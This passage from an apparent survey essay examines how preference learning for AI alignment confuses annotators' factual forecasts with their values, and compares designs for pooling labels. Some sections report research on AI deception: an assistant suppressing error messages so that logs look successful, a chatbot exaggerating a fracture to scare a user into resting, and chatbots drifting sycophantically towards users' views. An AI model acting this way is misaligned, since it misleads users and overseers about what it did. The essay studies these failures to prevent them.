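The double cares nine times as much about what happens if the injury is a strain, which exactly offsets the lower probability the double gives to a strain. The two annotators would therefore agree about every response, not just the two compared here. A weighted sum with no group belief has the same indeterminacy, and *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* states it for individuals. If values can vary freely with the state, choices reveal only which states a person considers impossible.

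Describing outcomes more fully doesn't help tell beliefs apart from values. If "missing the race for nothing" becomes a separate outcome, it can occur only when the injury is a strain, so no comparison can hold that outcome fixed while changing the state.

In Tsakas's example, an illness has paralysed a man, and his wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference implies that she gives his recovery a probability of 0.9. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, the implied probability is 0.75. Savage knew about this difficulty in inferring beliefs from choices and told Robert Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

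Tsakas's solution is to add a fact that the person has no stake in once the original state is settled. Suppose the wife learns that her husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Given his eventual health, she doesn't care which he received. A bet on the treatment that pays only if he recovers therefore reveals her belief about the treatment in that case, whatever money is then worth to her. Suppose such bets show that she would give the drug a probability of 0.6 if he recovered and 0.2 if he didn't. Her overall probability for the drug is 0.5, so her probability $q$ of recovery must satisfy

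$$0.6\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.5,$$

which gives $q = 0.75$.

The method replaces the doubtful assumption that she values money equally in both states with a more plausible one about the drug. Tsakas also reviews methods based on how choices change when people receive information or can influence the state themselves. All of these methods need data that ordinary preference labels don't contain.

### When annotators can see some of the consequences

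Separating beliefs from values is easier if annotators see part of what happens. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who compare short records of a system at work, such as a few moves in a chess game. Let $z_t$ be the system's situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ its action. In their model, a person scores a record by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(z_t, a_t) + V(z_T),$$

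and the difference between two scores determines the probability of each choice through the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward $r$ measures how good each recorded step is, and $V$ is how much reward the person expects after the record ends. The usual model leaves out $V$. It would interpret a preference for games in which the opponent loses a queen as a desire to capture queens, even if the person only wants to win.

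Marklund and Van Roy prove that $r$ can be recovered under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences among random futures of unlimited length. The second is that the person prefers one record to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must imagine these futures using one fixed account of how the system acts and how the world responds, and under that account, how often each situation occurs in the long run must not depend on the starting point. Some pair $(r, V)$ then represents the person's comparisons, and the $r$ in any such pair also represents their preferences among futures.

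If two records end in the same situation, $V$ cancels and the person's choice between them depends only on $r$. Errors in the person's account of the world affect only $V$, so they don't change this choice.

In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and emerge on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from each person's choices, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning took longer when $V$ was large, and using pairs of records with the same ending sped it up.

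The method is less useful for written advice. An annotator who compares two replies to the runner doesn't see whether the runner races or breaks a bone. Everything that matters happens after the record ends, so it is all included in $V$, and $r$ remains unknown. To learn $r$, a developer would need annotators to compare continuations that show the consequences.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that using the usual model anyway can make a system treat promising positions as ends in themselves. This happens if people compare single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the situations together, because the fitted reward then equals $V$ plus a constant.

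Even a slight confusion between $r$ and $V$ can be disastrous. To put illustrative numbers on their example, suppose a system loses 1 by passing through a preparatory stage, gains 20 at its goal, and then has to wait about 100 steps before it can try again. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the fitted reward wrongly assigns 1 to the preparatory stage. Under this fitted reward, staying there forever earns 1 per step and the full cycle earns only about 0.21, so the system stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. The theorem covers only this simple environment, but the people's expectations in it are correct, so better-informed annotators would not prevent the failure.

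### Beliefs about the system

Annotators also have beliefs about the system they help train. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car can drive it without swerving. In their model, a step's score is how much better it is than what the annotator imagines the system would do, assuming the system acts as imagined afterwards.

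They also bound the cost of a mistaken belief. Let $\delta$ be the annotator's error about the long-run value of one action in one situation, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. If $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, then

$$J_{\text{trained}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where "best" means the best policy that any labelling of the same pairs could produce. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 could cost up to 10. The bound assumes noiseless labels on single steps and a policy that obeys every label and makes a separate choice for each situation. A language model doesn't fit this description, since changing its behaviour on one prompt affects others.

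In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the system moved at random and how often the annotator thought it did. Training worked best with a correct belief at three of the four rates of random movement. At the other rate, 10 per cent, it worked better when the annotator assumed the system never moved at random.

In the experiment on people, footage of crashes shifted labels towards cautious driving. The experiment used 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 people recruited, after attention checks and balancing the groups, and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. If we picked one person at random from each of the two groups that saw footage, the one who had seen crashes would give the more cautious answers about 65 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. It is unclear whether the footage changed people's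 beliefs or their values, which is an instance of the identification problem.

Knowing annotators' beliefs can resolve that problem. Anna and Dev both prefer light training by 0.2, but if a developer knows that Anna gives a strain a probability of 0.9 and Dev gives it 0.5, the developer can subtract 0.2 from each probability to get their values for missing the race, 0.7 and 0.3. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that knowing annotators' beliefs isn't always enough when the annotators see only part of what a system did.

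In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the annotator sees only a log, which looks the same after a successful installation whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the annotator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant suppressed them, their labels reveal only a weighted average of how they value the two cases. Raising the value of success with suppressed errors by 9 and lowering the value of ordinary success by 1 would leave every label unchanged. A developer could therefore infer that the annotator wants the assistant to suppress errors.

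To state the general result, let $G$ be the value of each complete course of events, and let $B$ be the matrix of probabilities that the annotator assigns to each course of events after each observation. With unlimited data and a correct model of the annotator's beliefs and choices, the labels determine $G$ only up to a constant and any $G'$ that satisfies

$$B\,G' = 0$$

and could itself arise from a reward on individual situations. The second condition sometimes leaves no such $G'$ except zero, and then the values can be recovered. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs also cause only small errors in the inferred values. In four simulated tests, the usual method never found the best policy, while a method that used the annotator's beliefs found it three times, one of which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

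The usual method can also reward deception. Suppose it ranks a policy best, but the policy is not truly best. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what people observe, this policy must have one or both of these faults compared with a truly best policy that the method rejects. It makes people overestimate its results more, or it sacrifices real value so that they underestimate its results less.

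People don't form probabilities over complete courses of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes their beliefs in terms of broader features. Suppose an evaluator values finishing a task at $a$ and hiding errors at $b$. After one log they believe these features are present to degrees 0.9 and 0.1, and after another to degrees 0.4 and 0.6. Their two ratings, $0.9a + 0.1b$ and $0.4a + 0.6b$, determine both values. If every log left the two beliefs in the same ratio, no number of ratings would determine both. Lang and Forré prove that if linear combinations of the evaluator's beliefs after different observations can reproduce every mix of features that could occur, the evaluator's ratings determine the value of everything the system could do. The developer still has to know those beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that a large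 pretrained model might supply a good enough substitute, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test this.

### From one annotator to a pool

These recovery results concern one annotator at a time. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator, and Marklund and Van Roy fitted the two people in their simulation separately.

Their model nevertheless implies that if two records end in the same situation, $V$ cancels for every annotator, however much the annotators' expectations differ. Pooled labels on such pairs therefore depend only on the annotators' values, though the developer still has to combine those values when they conflict.

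For other comparisons, an annotator's beliefs and values are both part of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences labels but is missing from the training data. Pooled training then ranks responses by Borda score, which gives too little weight to extreme utilities. In one example, a few low-income students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants (US government grants for students in financial need), but training underweights their interest. An extreme expected utility can come from a confident forecast or a strong desire, and the Borda score underweights both.

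Anonymous labels don't even show how much annotators differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves this for estimators that minimise an average loss over the data, as ordinary reward-model training does. None of them can consistently estimate how much the utility gap between two responses varies across annotators unless the data include information about the annotators.

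Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe exactly what remains unknown. Code each label as $+1$ or $-1$. For a given pair of responses, let $\mu$ be the average label, $\tau$ the variance between annotators' own average labels, and $\alpha$ the share of cases in which an annotator has no preference but the interface forces a choice. If forced choices are fair coin flips, anonymous labels determine $\mu$ but allow any $\tau$ and $\alpha$ that satisfy

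$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

An even split between two responses could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences ($\tau = 1$), from annotators who each waver between the responses ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$), or from annotators with no preference at all ($\alpha = 1$).

Researchers can measure $\alpha$ by letting annotators abstain, and $\tau$ by asking the same person the same question twice. $\tau$ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree. If these rates are 50 and 20 per cent, $\tau$ is 0.6. The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their views, so it would overstate $\tau$ if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

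Neither measure separates beliefs from values. Anna disagrees with Ben because of his forecast and with Carla because of her values, and both disagreements would persist if we asked them again. Saravanan and colleagues consider a rule that personalises responses when persistent disagreement is high. That makes sense for Anna and Carla, who want different things. But if the disagreement is factual, personalisation gives each user advice based on the forecast they already hold, even if that forecast is wrong.

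### Labels without a stable preference behind them

Researchers who try to infer an annotator's beliefs and values assume that the annotator has both. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person rated nearly identical material differently. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20 per cent of such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36 per cent, although the paired items were less alike. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

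The researchers classified 44 cases in which one person had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They judged that in 57 per cent of these cases the person had no real preference to report. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often annotators in general give ratings without a real preference.

When the PluriHarms researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts reversed. More consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the removal made the verdicts stricter. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will appear consistent whether or not they read carefully. The figure is also for harm ratings of prompts, and comparisons between responses might be more or less stable.

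A forced choice can also record a preference when an annotator finds two responses equally acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt separately. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, which would not appear in a dataset that records only the winner. However, the study doesn't show that particular responses attracted unusual agreement. Participants accepted 65 per cent of responses overall, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved response.

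### How much disagreement is factual?

No published study seems to measure how much disagreement among annotators is factual and how much is evaluative. Zhang and colleagues' categories don't separate the two. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates mistakes, such as lapses of attention, from disagreements in which annotators draw on their "personal belief systems and experiences". The second category can include disagreements about both facts and values.

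One could measure how much of the annotators' disagreement is factual by giving them the same forecast and asking them to label again. If all four of the runner's annotators accepted a 0.8 probability of a strain, Ben would switch to light training and only Carla would still recommend rest. The number of pairs who disagree would fall from four to three, so a quarter of the disagreement would appear factual. But if the shared probability were 0.97, Carla would switch too, and all the disagreement would appear factual. The result depends on the forecast because each label depends on both beliefs and values.

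Annotators could also label again after learning the outcome. Liang and colleagues collected ratings after simulated outcomes, but they did so to train better assistants rather than to measure disagreement. In the runner example, revealing the outcome would hide real differences in values, because every annotator prefers training if the injury is known to be a strain and rest if it is known to be a fracture.

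New information can also create disagreement. The bypass annotators, for example, would disagree if they both accepted the same forecast, whatever it was. Studies that examine only the pairs on which annotators disagree would therefore miss unanimous labels that depend on conflicting forecasts.

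## What each design keeps and gives up

A developer who can't separate annotators' beliefs from their values still has to decide whose forecasts will count. They can leave forecasting to the annotators, supply one forecast for everybody, help annotators reach similar forecasts, or ask each annotator to state their own. The table compares five designs. Its conclusions about the bypass come from calculations that weight the two annotators equally, not from experiments.

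| Design | Verdict on the bypass | Pareto condition it keeps | Who controls the beliefs | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pooled labels:** one response-level reward for everyone | Bypass | Ex ante for single responses, given enough labels and a flexible model | Each annotator, unseen by the developer | Anonymous comparisons of responses |
| **Scored outcomes:** an outcome-level reward and a separate probability model | Repair | Ex post | Whoever builds the probability model | Judgments of outcomes, and forecasts |
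| **Shared evidence:** annotators study or discuss the same facts, then label | Repair if their forecasts converge, bypass if they stay far apart | Both, if forecasts converge and training yields a weighted sum | Whoever selects the evidence, and the annotators who interpret it | Labels from informed annotators |
| **Separate rewards:** one response-level reward per person or group, and an explicit rule for combining them | Bypass, if the rule is an average | Ex ante, if the rule is a weighted sum with positive weights | Each annotator | Labels linked to people or groups |
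| **Stated reasons:** annotators also give reasons or probabilities | A warning, but no ranking | Ex ante for agreements that pass a check, one pair at a time | The developer, who decides what to do about a warning | Labels with reasons, or with probabilities and values |

### Better estimates from pooled labels

Pooled labels cost the least to collect, but the resulting scores depend on which other responses are in the data, as the example of near-copies showed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* used Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much different political groups liked each answer to 1,519 questions, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This changed the ranking by Borda score for 306 questions and the top answer for 136, even though the groups' average utilities don't depend on how often an answer appears.

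Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous labels. Ordinary fitting tries to match how often annotators choose each response. Their method tries only to give the more popular response in each pair the higher score. It works if tastes are symmetric, meaning that people's departures from the average utility are as likely to go one way as the opposite way. Write $\bar u$ for average utility. Under symmetry,

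$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\bar u(y) - \bar u(y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12\big),$$

so the majority always favours the response with the higher average. In a simulation with "digital twins", artificial annotators modelled on real people, the method disagreed with the population's average preferences 8 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for ordinary fitting. The simulation didn't assume symmetry.

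Ordinary fitting and the sign estimator can both favour the option with lower average utility when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer $y$ to $y'$ by 1, while the other 30 per cent prefer $y'$ by 10. Average utility favours $y'$ by 2.3, but $y$ gets 51 per cent of the labels. Aouad and colleagues use a similar case to criticise ordinary fitting, but the sign estimator also favours $y$ because it follows the majority.

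Even a perfect estimate of average expected utility favours the bypass. Better estimation can therefore help a reward satisfy ex ante Pareto, but it can't remove the conflict with statewise dominance.

### Separate rewards and explicit rules

A developer who fits a reward for each group must choose a rule for combining them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for averaging. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of anyone's scores, so a sound rule should give the same ranking after we add a constant to one group's rewards. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, which excludes the MaxMin rule discussed earlier and rules that multiply the groups' rewards.

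Anonymous labels can't reveal the average in general, but a little information about annotators helps. Let $\Delta_i$ be annotator $i$'s utility gap between two responses, and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the share who choose the first response is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_i).$$

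When $\bar\Delta$ is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement moves the share towards one half and makes the average gap look too small. A developer who links each label to another by the same annotator can estimate the variance and approximately correct for it.

An exact method needs a label from every type of annotator on every pair. If the types choose independently, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y)}{P(\text{all choose } y')} = \prod_i \frac{\sigma(\Delta_i)}{\sigma(-\Delta_i)} = e^{\sum_i \Delta_i}.$$

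The unanimous labels alone are therefore enough to determine the sum of the utility gaps. The paper uses them to build a training loss that leads to the right policy without a separate reward model. It also proves that, with more than three types, every such loss must discard the pairs on which types disagree.

In the bypass example, this method trains on the agreement that Mongin distrusted. The annotators agree on the bypass 33 per cent of the time and on the repair 18 per cent of the time. The method discards the other 49 per cent, where they disagree, and trains on unanimous labels that favour the bypass by 65 to 35.

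Keeping only the pairs on which all types agree can also waste a lot of data. Ten nearly indifferent types would agree on only about one pair in 500. In an experiment with three artificial types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, this design's loss function raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. But the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels. Fitting one reward model per type and averaging their rewards uses all the data, but requires training and storing several models.

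Some recent datasets suit this approach. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to follow their own opinions rather than guess what the company or other people might value. That instruction removes one source of confusion, but a personal opinion about a bypass still includes a forecast of its effects.

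Averaging gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine rules that remove this incentive, including random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Their rules satisfy what they call unanimity, which is much weaker than ex ante Pareto because it applies only when everyone has identical preferences. In the earlier example, two annotators each valued response B at 0.9, while one valued A at 1 and C at 0, and the other valued them the opposite way. Random dictatorship gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both would prefer B.

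Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual. If the developer measures harm in annotators' own expected utilities, this limit doesn't block the bypass, because both annotators expect to gain 0.3 over the repair, even though one of them will have lost 0.6 once the effect is known. To limit realised harm, the developer would need utilities for outcomes.

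### Keeping several rewards

A developer can also keep the rewards separate. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small collection of reward functions to reproduce the division of opinion. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, reward functions with about 70 per cent of the total weight should score $y$ higher. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward function. A chatbot can show users answers from all the policies, let users choose one, or sample a policy for each request.

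The collection can be small. If we drew 25 annotators at random and used their rewards, the expected squared error in the share for any pair would be at most $1/(4 \times 25) = 0.01$, a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. But developers don't have the annotators' true rewards, and finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard. The paper instead adds rewards one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

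A perfectly calibrated collection respects unanimity between single responses, because every reward in it must agree with the annotators when they all prefer the same response. If annotators labelled the responses without noise, no reward in the collection would therefore favour the repair over the bypass. Their conflict would appear only if they compared outcomes instead, in which case half the weight would go to rewards that put growth above the repair and half to rewards that put it below.

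The rewards may not match anyone's actual views. The bypass annotators hold two opposite rankings, growth > repair > quiet and quiet > repair > growth, which split opinion evenly on every pair. Two people with the rankings repair > growth > quiet and quiet > growth > repair would produce the same split. Without annotator identities, the method can't distinguish these populations, so a chatbot could present a user with a viewpoint that no annotator holds.

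### Scoring outcomes with a separate forecast

The closest working example of scored outcomes is the shopping-assistant experiment by Liang and colleagues, which compared immediate ratings with ratings given after a simulated outcome. For a response $y$ that leads to the outcome $y(s)$ in state $s$, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$\sum_s p_i(s \mid y)\,u_i\big(y(s)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s q(s)\,u_i\big(y(s)\big).$$

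When the evaluator makes the forecast, it can depend on what the response told them, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by making them too optimistic. If the forecast $q$ instead comes from a simulator that never sees the conversation, the simulator may be wrong, but the assistant can't improve its score by misleading it. An assistant trained this way only on shopping conversations also did better on general tests of truthfulness than one trained on immediate ratings.

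The simulator gives everyone the same forecast, whatever they believed before. If the weights are equal, the forecast doesn't affect the verdict on the bypass. But if annotator 1 has a weight of 0.7, the verdict depends on the forecast, so whoever builds the simulator decides the result.

Comparisons of simulated outcomes, like comparisons of responses, lose information about how strongly annotators prefer one option to another. In either state, the bypass annotators' noiseless labels split evenly, so the two responses tie even though the repair has the higher total utility. The developer needs ratings on a common scale or comparisons with lotteries to both keep ex post Pareto and choose the better compromise.

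Rewarding outcomes also creates an incentive for a different kind of deception, which Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, call the "paternalism loophole". A system may learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, with better results. A chatbot could tell the runner that the bone is certainly fractured to frighten them into resting. If the outcome is good by everyone's values, a reward based only on outcomes does not penalize the deception.

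### Fixing a factual floor first

Kazeev and Phan respond with requirements that a system must meet before anyone's values count. The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so. It can't lie to get a better result, and it can refuse when no permitted answer exists. Once these requirements are met, pluralism applies to local conventions and to trade-offs where no external test shows that one side is right.

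Their examples of such trade-offs include growth against conservation, so the proposal fits the bypass well. Annotators would decide how growth compares with quiet, and estimates of how likely each is would come from evidence. The developer would judge forecasts by their record, using scoring rules that give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe.

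The floor rejects a false answer even when every annotator prefers it, so ex ante Pareto applies only among responses that meet the floor's requirements. People may well approve of this restriction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that users requested truthfulness more than any other value, yet sometimes chose answers with more errors. A developer who enforces accuracy goes against those choices but follows what the same people asked for in general.

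An accuracy floor is easier to enforce for settled facts than for forecasts. It excludes false claims about past traffic, but a single bypass has no track record to check forecasts against. Two forecasters with equally good records elsewhere may put the chance that this bypass brings growth at 30 and 80 per cent. With a weight of 0.7 on annotator 1, those forecasts lead to different recommendations. The floor narrows the range of acceptable beliefs, but someone still has to choose among them.

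### Sharing evidence before labelling

A developer can give all the annotators the same information but leave the final forecast to them. For the bypass, the developer could provide traffic records from similar towns and arguments from both sides, and let the annotators discuss them. If the annotators reached the same forecast, at least one of them would stop preferring the bypass, and the repair would have the higher average expected utility.

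Partial convergence in beliefs may not change either annotator's label. Annotator 2 starts with odds of 1 to 9 on growth and prefers the bypass until those odds reach 2 to 3. Suppose the records are five times as likely if the bypass will bring growth as if it will leave the town quiet. Annotator 2's probability of growth rises from 0.1 to 0.36, and annotator 1's rises from 0.9 to 0.98. Both have updated correctly, and both still choose the bypass. The records would have to be more than six times as likely under growth to change annotator 2's label.

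Discussion doesn't guarantee convergence either. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) describes an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured discussion and converged very little. If annotators do converge, the developer has to check whether they learned something or deferred to the most confident speaker. Recording their forecasts before and after discussion, with the evidence behind each change, would help.

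When this works, the labels reflect what annotators want once they are informed, which may differ from what they wanted at the start. The design therefore satisfies ex ante Pareto for their informed preferences but may violate it for their initial ones. It also gives considerable influence to whoever selects the records.

### Asking for reasons or probabilities

The most direct way to find spurious unanimity is to also ask annotators how likely growth is and how good each outcome would be. The bypass annotators' answers would show that their agreement fails the no-betting test. The developer could then collect better evidence, score the outcomes, or have the chatbot explain what the choice depends on. Deleting the suspect labels isn't enough, because the reward model would still score both responses by extrapolating from similar responses.

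Recent projects collect reasons more often than probabilities. In August 2025, OpenAI described an exercise in which participants ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices, and scored and wrote rubrics (criteria for a good response). *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with such rubrics, so that developers can inspect why a crowd preferred a response. According to *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), the dataset contains each person's own ranking and a ranking of what they think would be best for the world, and people could mark responses as unacceptable.

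Asking each person for two rankings would not expose the problem with the bypass, because each annotator could put the bypass first in both. Rubrics might expose it, since annotator 1 would probably reward advice that brings growth, and annotator 2 advice that keeps the town quiet. But whoever applies the rubrics has to forecast the bypass's effect to decide which criterion it meets. If a language model scores responses against the rubrics, its forecast replaces the annotators'.

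Summaries can hide the conflict again. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes condensing many people's labels, reasons and general statements of value into a short list of principles for an AI system. Both bypass annotators could endorse the principle that advice should make the town a better place to live. To detect spurious unanimity, a developer would have to keep the individual reasons.

People also leave their values unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 82 per cent of the papers it sampled use preferences as a stand-in for values. But *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for preferring chatbot responses in conversations about values or controversies, and only 11.4 per cent of the feedback explicitly mentioned agreement with the person's values. More of the choices may have depended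 on values, since people don't always state what seems obvious to them.

Koçak and colleagues found evidence of this habit in podcast interviews about AI. They used several language models to break speakers' arguments into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and to supply the premises they left unstated. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgments implicit, compared with 5 per cent of their forecasts. If annotators write the same way, their explanations will reveal conflicting forecasts more readily than conflicting values, so asking directly about values seems worth the extra time.

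### Can developers separate facts from values?

Scoring outcomes and fixing a factual floor both assume that developers can assign forecasts and values to different sources. This is difficult for some concepts, such as loneliness. In an example from Koçak and colleagues, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, cites measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements, but questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people want. They disagree partly about what counts as "less lonely", so developers can't treat it simply as an outcome for a probability model to predict.

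Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) generalize the objection in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. People with different values also disagree about which facts matter, so a developer who lists the outcomes has already taken a position. In the bypass example, a traffic engineer might define a quiet town by its noise level, while a resident might mean a place where shopkeepers know their customers.

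A partial reply is to describe outcomes in more neutral terms. The probability model could forecast vehicles per hour and the number of new shops, and annotators could decide what those figures mean for the town. Kazeev and Phan add that where people dispute which outcome to measure, the choice of measure is itself a value trade-off. Neutral descriptions help with roads, where people can value the same forecast differently, but they help less with companionship, because there may be no neutral description that includes everything Huberman cares about. How far facts can be separated from values varies by topic. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers' disagreements about existential risk from AI came mainly from forecasts and causal claims.

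Another objection is that developers who ask engineers for the facts and residents only for their values may lose what residents know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people most exposed to a harm also tend to know more about its effects. Conitzer and colleagues likewise expect a diverse group to miss fewer important considerations. Developers can use residents' knowledge and still keep beliefs separate from values by collecting forecasts from residents too and weighting everyone's forecasts by evidence and track record. They should avoid giving a resident's forecast more weight because other people share that resident's values.

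Critics may also say that the choice of experts, and the commitment to accuracy itself, reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that accuracy can be tested against reality, whereas attitudes to gender roles or corruption have no comparable external test. Their reply is persuasive for claims that someone can check, but it offers less guidance on one-off forecasts, where experts may disagree for years and the developer's choice of model can decide the outcome.

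The remaining worry is paternalism, since an outcome-level reward can reject an option that everyone wants. An honesty requirement prevents the chatbot from misleading people for their own good, but the chatbot can still steer them by recommending the repair. A less intrusive chatbot would tell the council that the bypass could have either effect, give the evidence, and leave the decision open. Ordinary training may discourage such answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test of two chatbots and found that they tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave principled reasons for the change.

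### Negotiating standards instead of adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the collective ranking with standards suited to each AI system's role and negotiated by the people it affects. A driverless car would follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant would help its user without imposing unreasonable burdens on others. The stronger version of this *contractualist* view requires standards that nobody could reasonably reject. Annotators' labels would serve as evidence of how well a response meets a standard, not as votes on what the system's goals should be.

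The proposal does not require comparing every possible outcome on one scale. People who disagree about the value of growth may still agree that a public chatbot should cite its evidence and disclose its uncertainty. The proposal also permits rules that averaging would exclude. In one example, most users want a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders can veto this.

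Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several answers to the worry that negotiators may fail to agree. Developers could use standards that people *would* accept in a negotiation. People could use separate systems where their choices do little harm to others, and settle for minimum safety standards where the harm could be serious. The bypass needs a shared decision because it can't be built for only half the town. A negotiated standard for the chatbot might therefore require it to set out the conflicting forecasts and let the council weigh growth against quiet.

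Agreement on a standard can still be spurious. Both bypass annotators might accept the rule "recommend whatever the county's traffic model favours" because each expects the model's results to support their position, just as both camps earlier supported a two-thirds voting rule. Requiring reasons that nobody could reasonably reject offers some protection, since others don't have to accept a mistaken hope of winning as a reason. Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators with harmful values may write those values into the standard, so they want some requirements fixed in advance. The two proposals can be combined by keeping a few factual and legal requirements outside the negotiation, but someone then has to justify those requirements to people who had no say in them.

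### When the choice matters little

We can calculate how much the treatment of beliefs matters. With equal weights, compare an act's average expected utility, using each annotator's own beliefs, with its score under the annotators' average belief and average values. The difference is

$$\frac1n \sum_i U_i(f) - \sum_s \bar p(s)\,\bar u\big(f(s)\big) = \sum_s \operatorname{Cov}_i\Big(p_i(s),\, u_i\big(f(s)\big)\Big).$$

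The covariance across annotators is positive when those who consider a state more likely also place a higher value on the act's outcome in that state. For the bypass, it is 0.2 in each state. These covariances add up to 0.4, which is the whole difference between 0.9, which puts the bypass ahead of the repair, and 0.5, which puts it behind.

The two scores are equal when annotators share their beliefs or when their beliefs are uncorrelated with their values. Small differences in belief have limited effects, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for annotators' probabilities of growth and 0.3 for their values for each outcome. The two scores for the bypass could then differ by at most 0.03, too little to overturn the repair's lead of 0.1.

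Many requests satisfy these conditions well enough. Choosing between two poems hardly depends on forecasts, and annotators who check a calculation can all see whether it is right. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that standard reward modelling has done well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. But agreement on labels isn't sufficient, as the bypass example shows.

A pooled label is probably adequate for low-stakes advice, even when beliefs and values are correlated. If a user asks which of two cafés to try, a poor recommendation does little harm, and the user can choose differently next time. When advice affects only the person asking, the chatbot can also supply the evidence and let them apply their own values. The extra work of collecting outcome scores or stated forecasts seems easiest to justify for advice that affects many people, is hard to reverse, and depends on facts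 that people with different values also disagree about.
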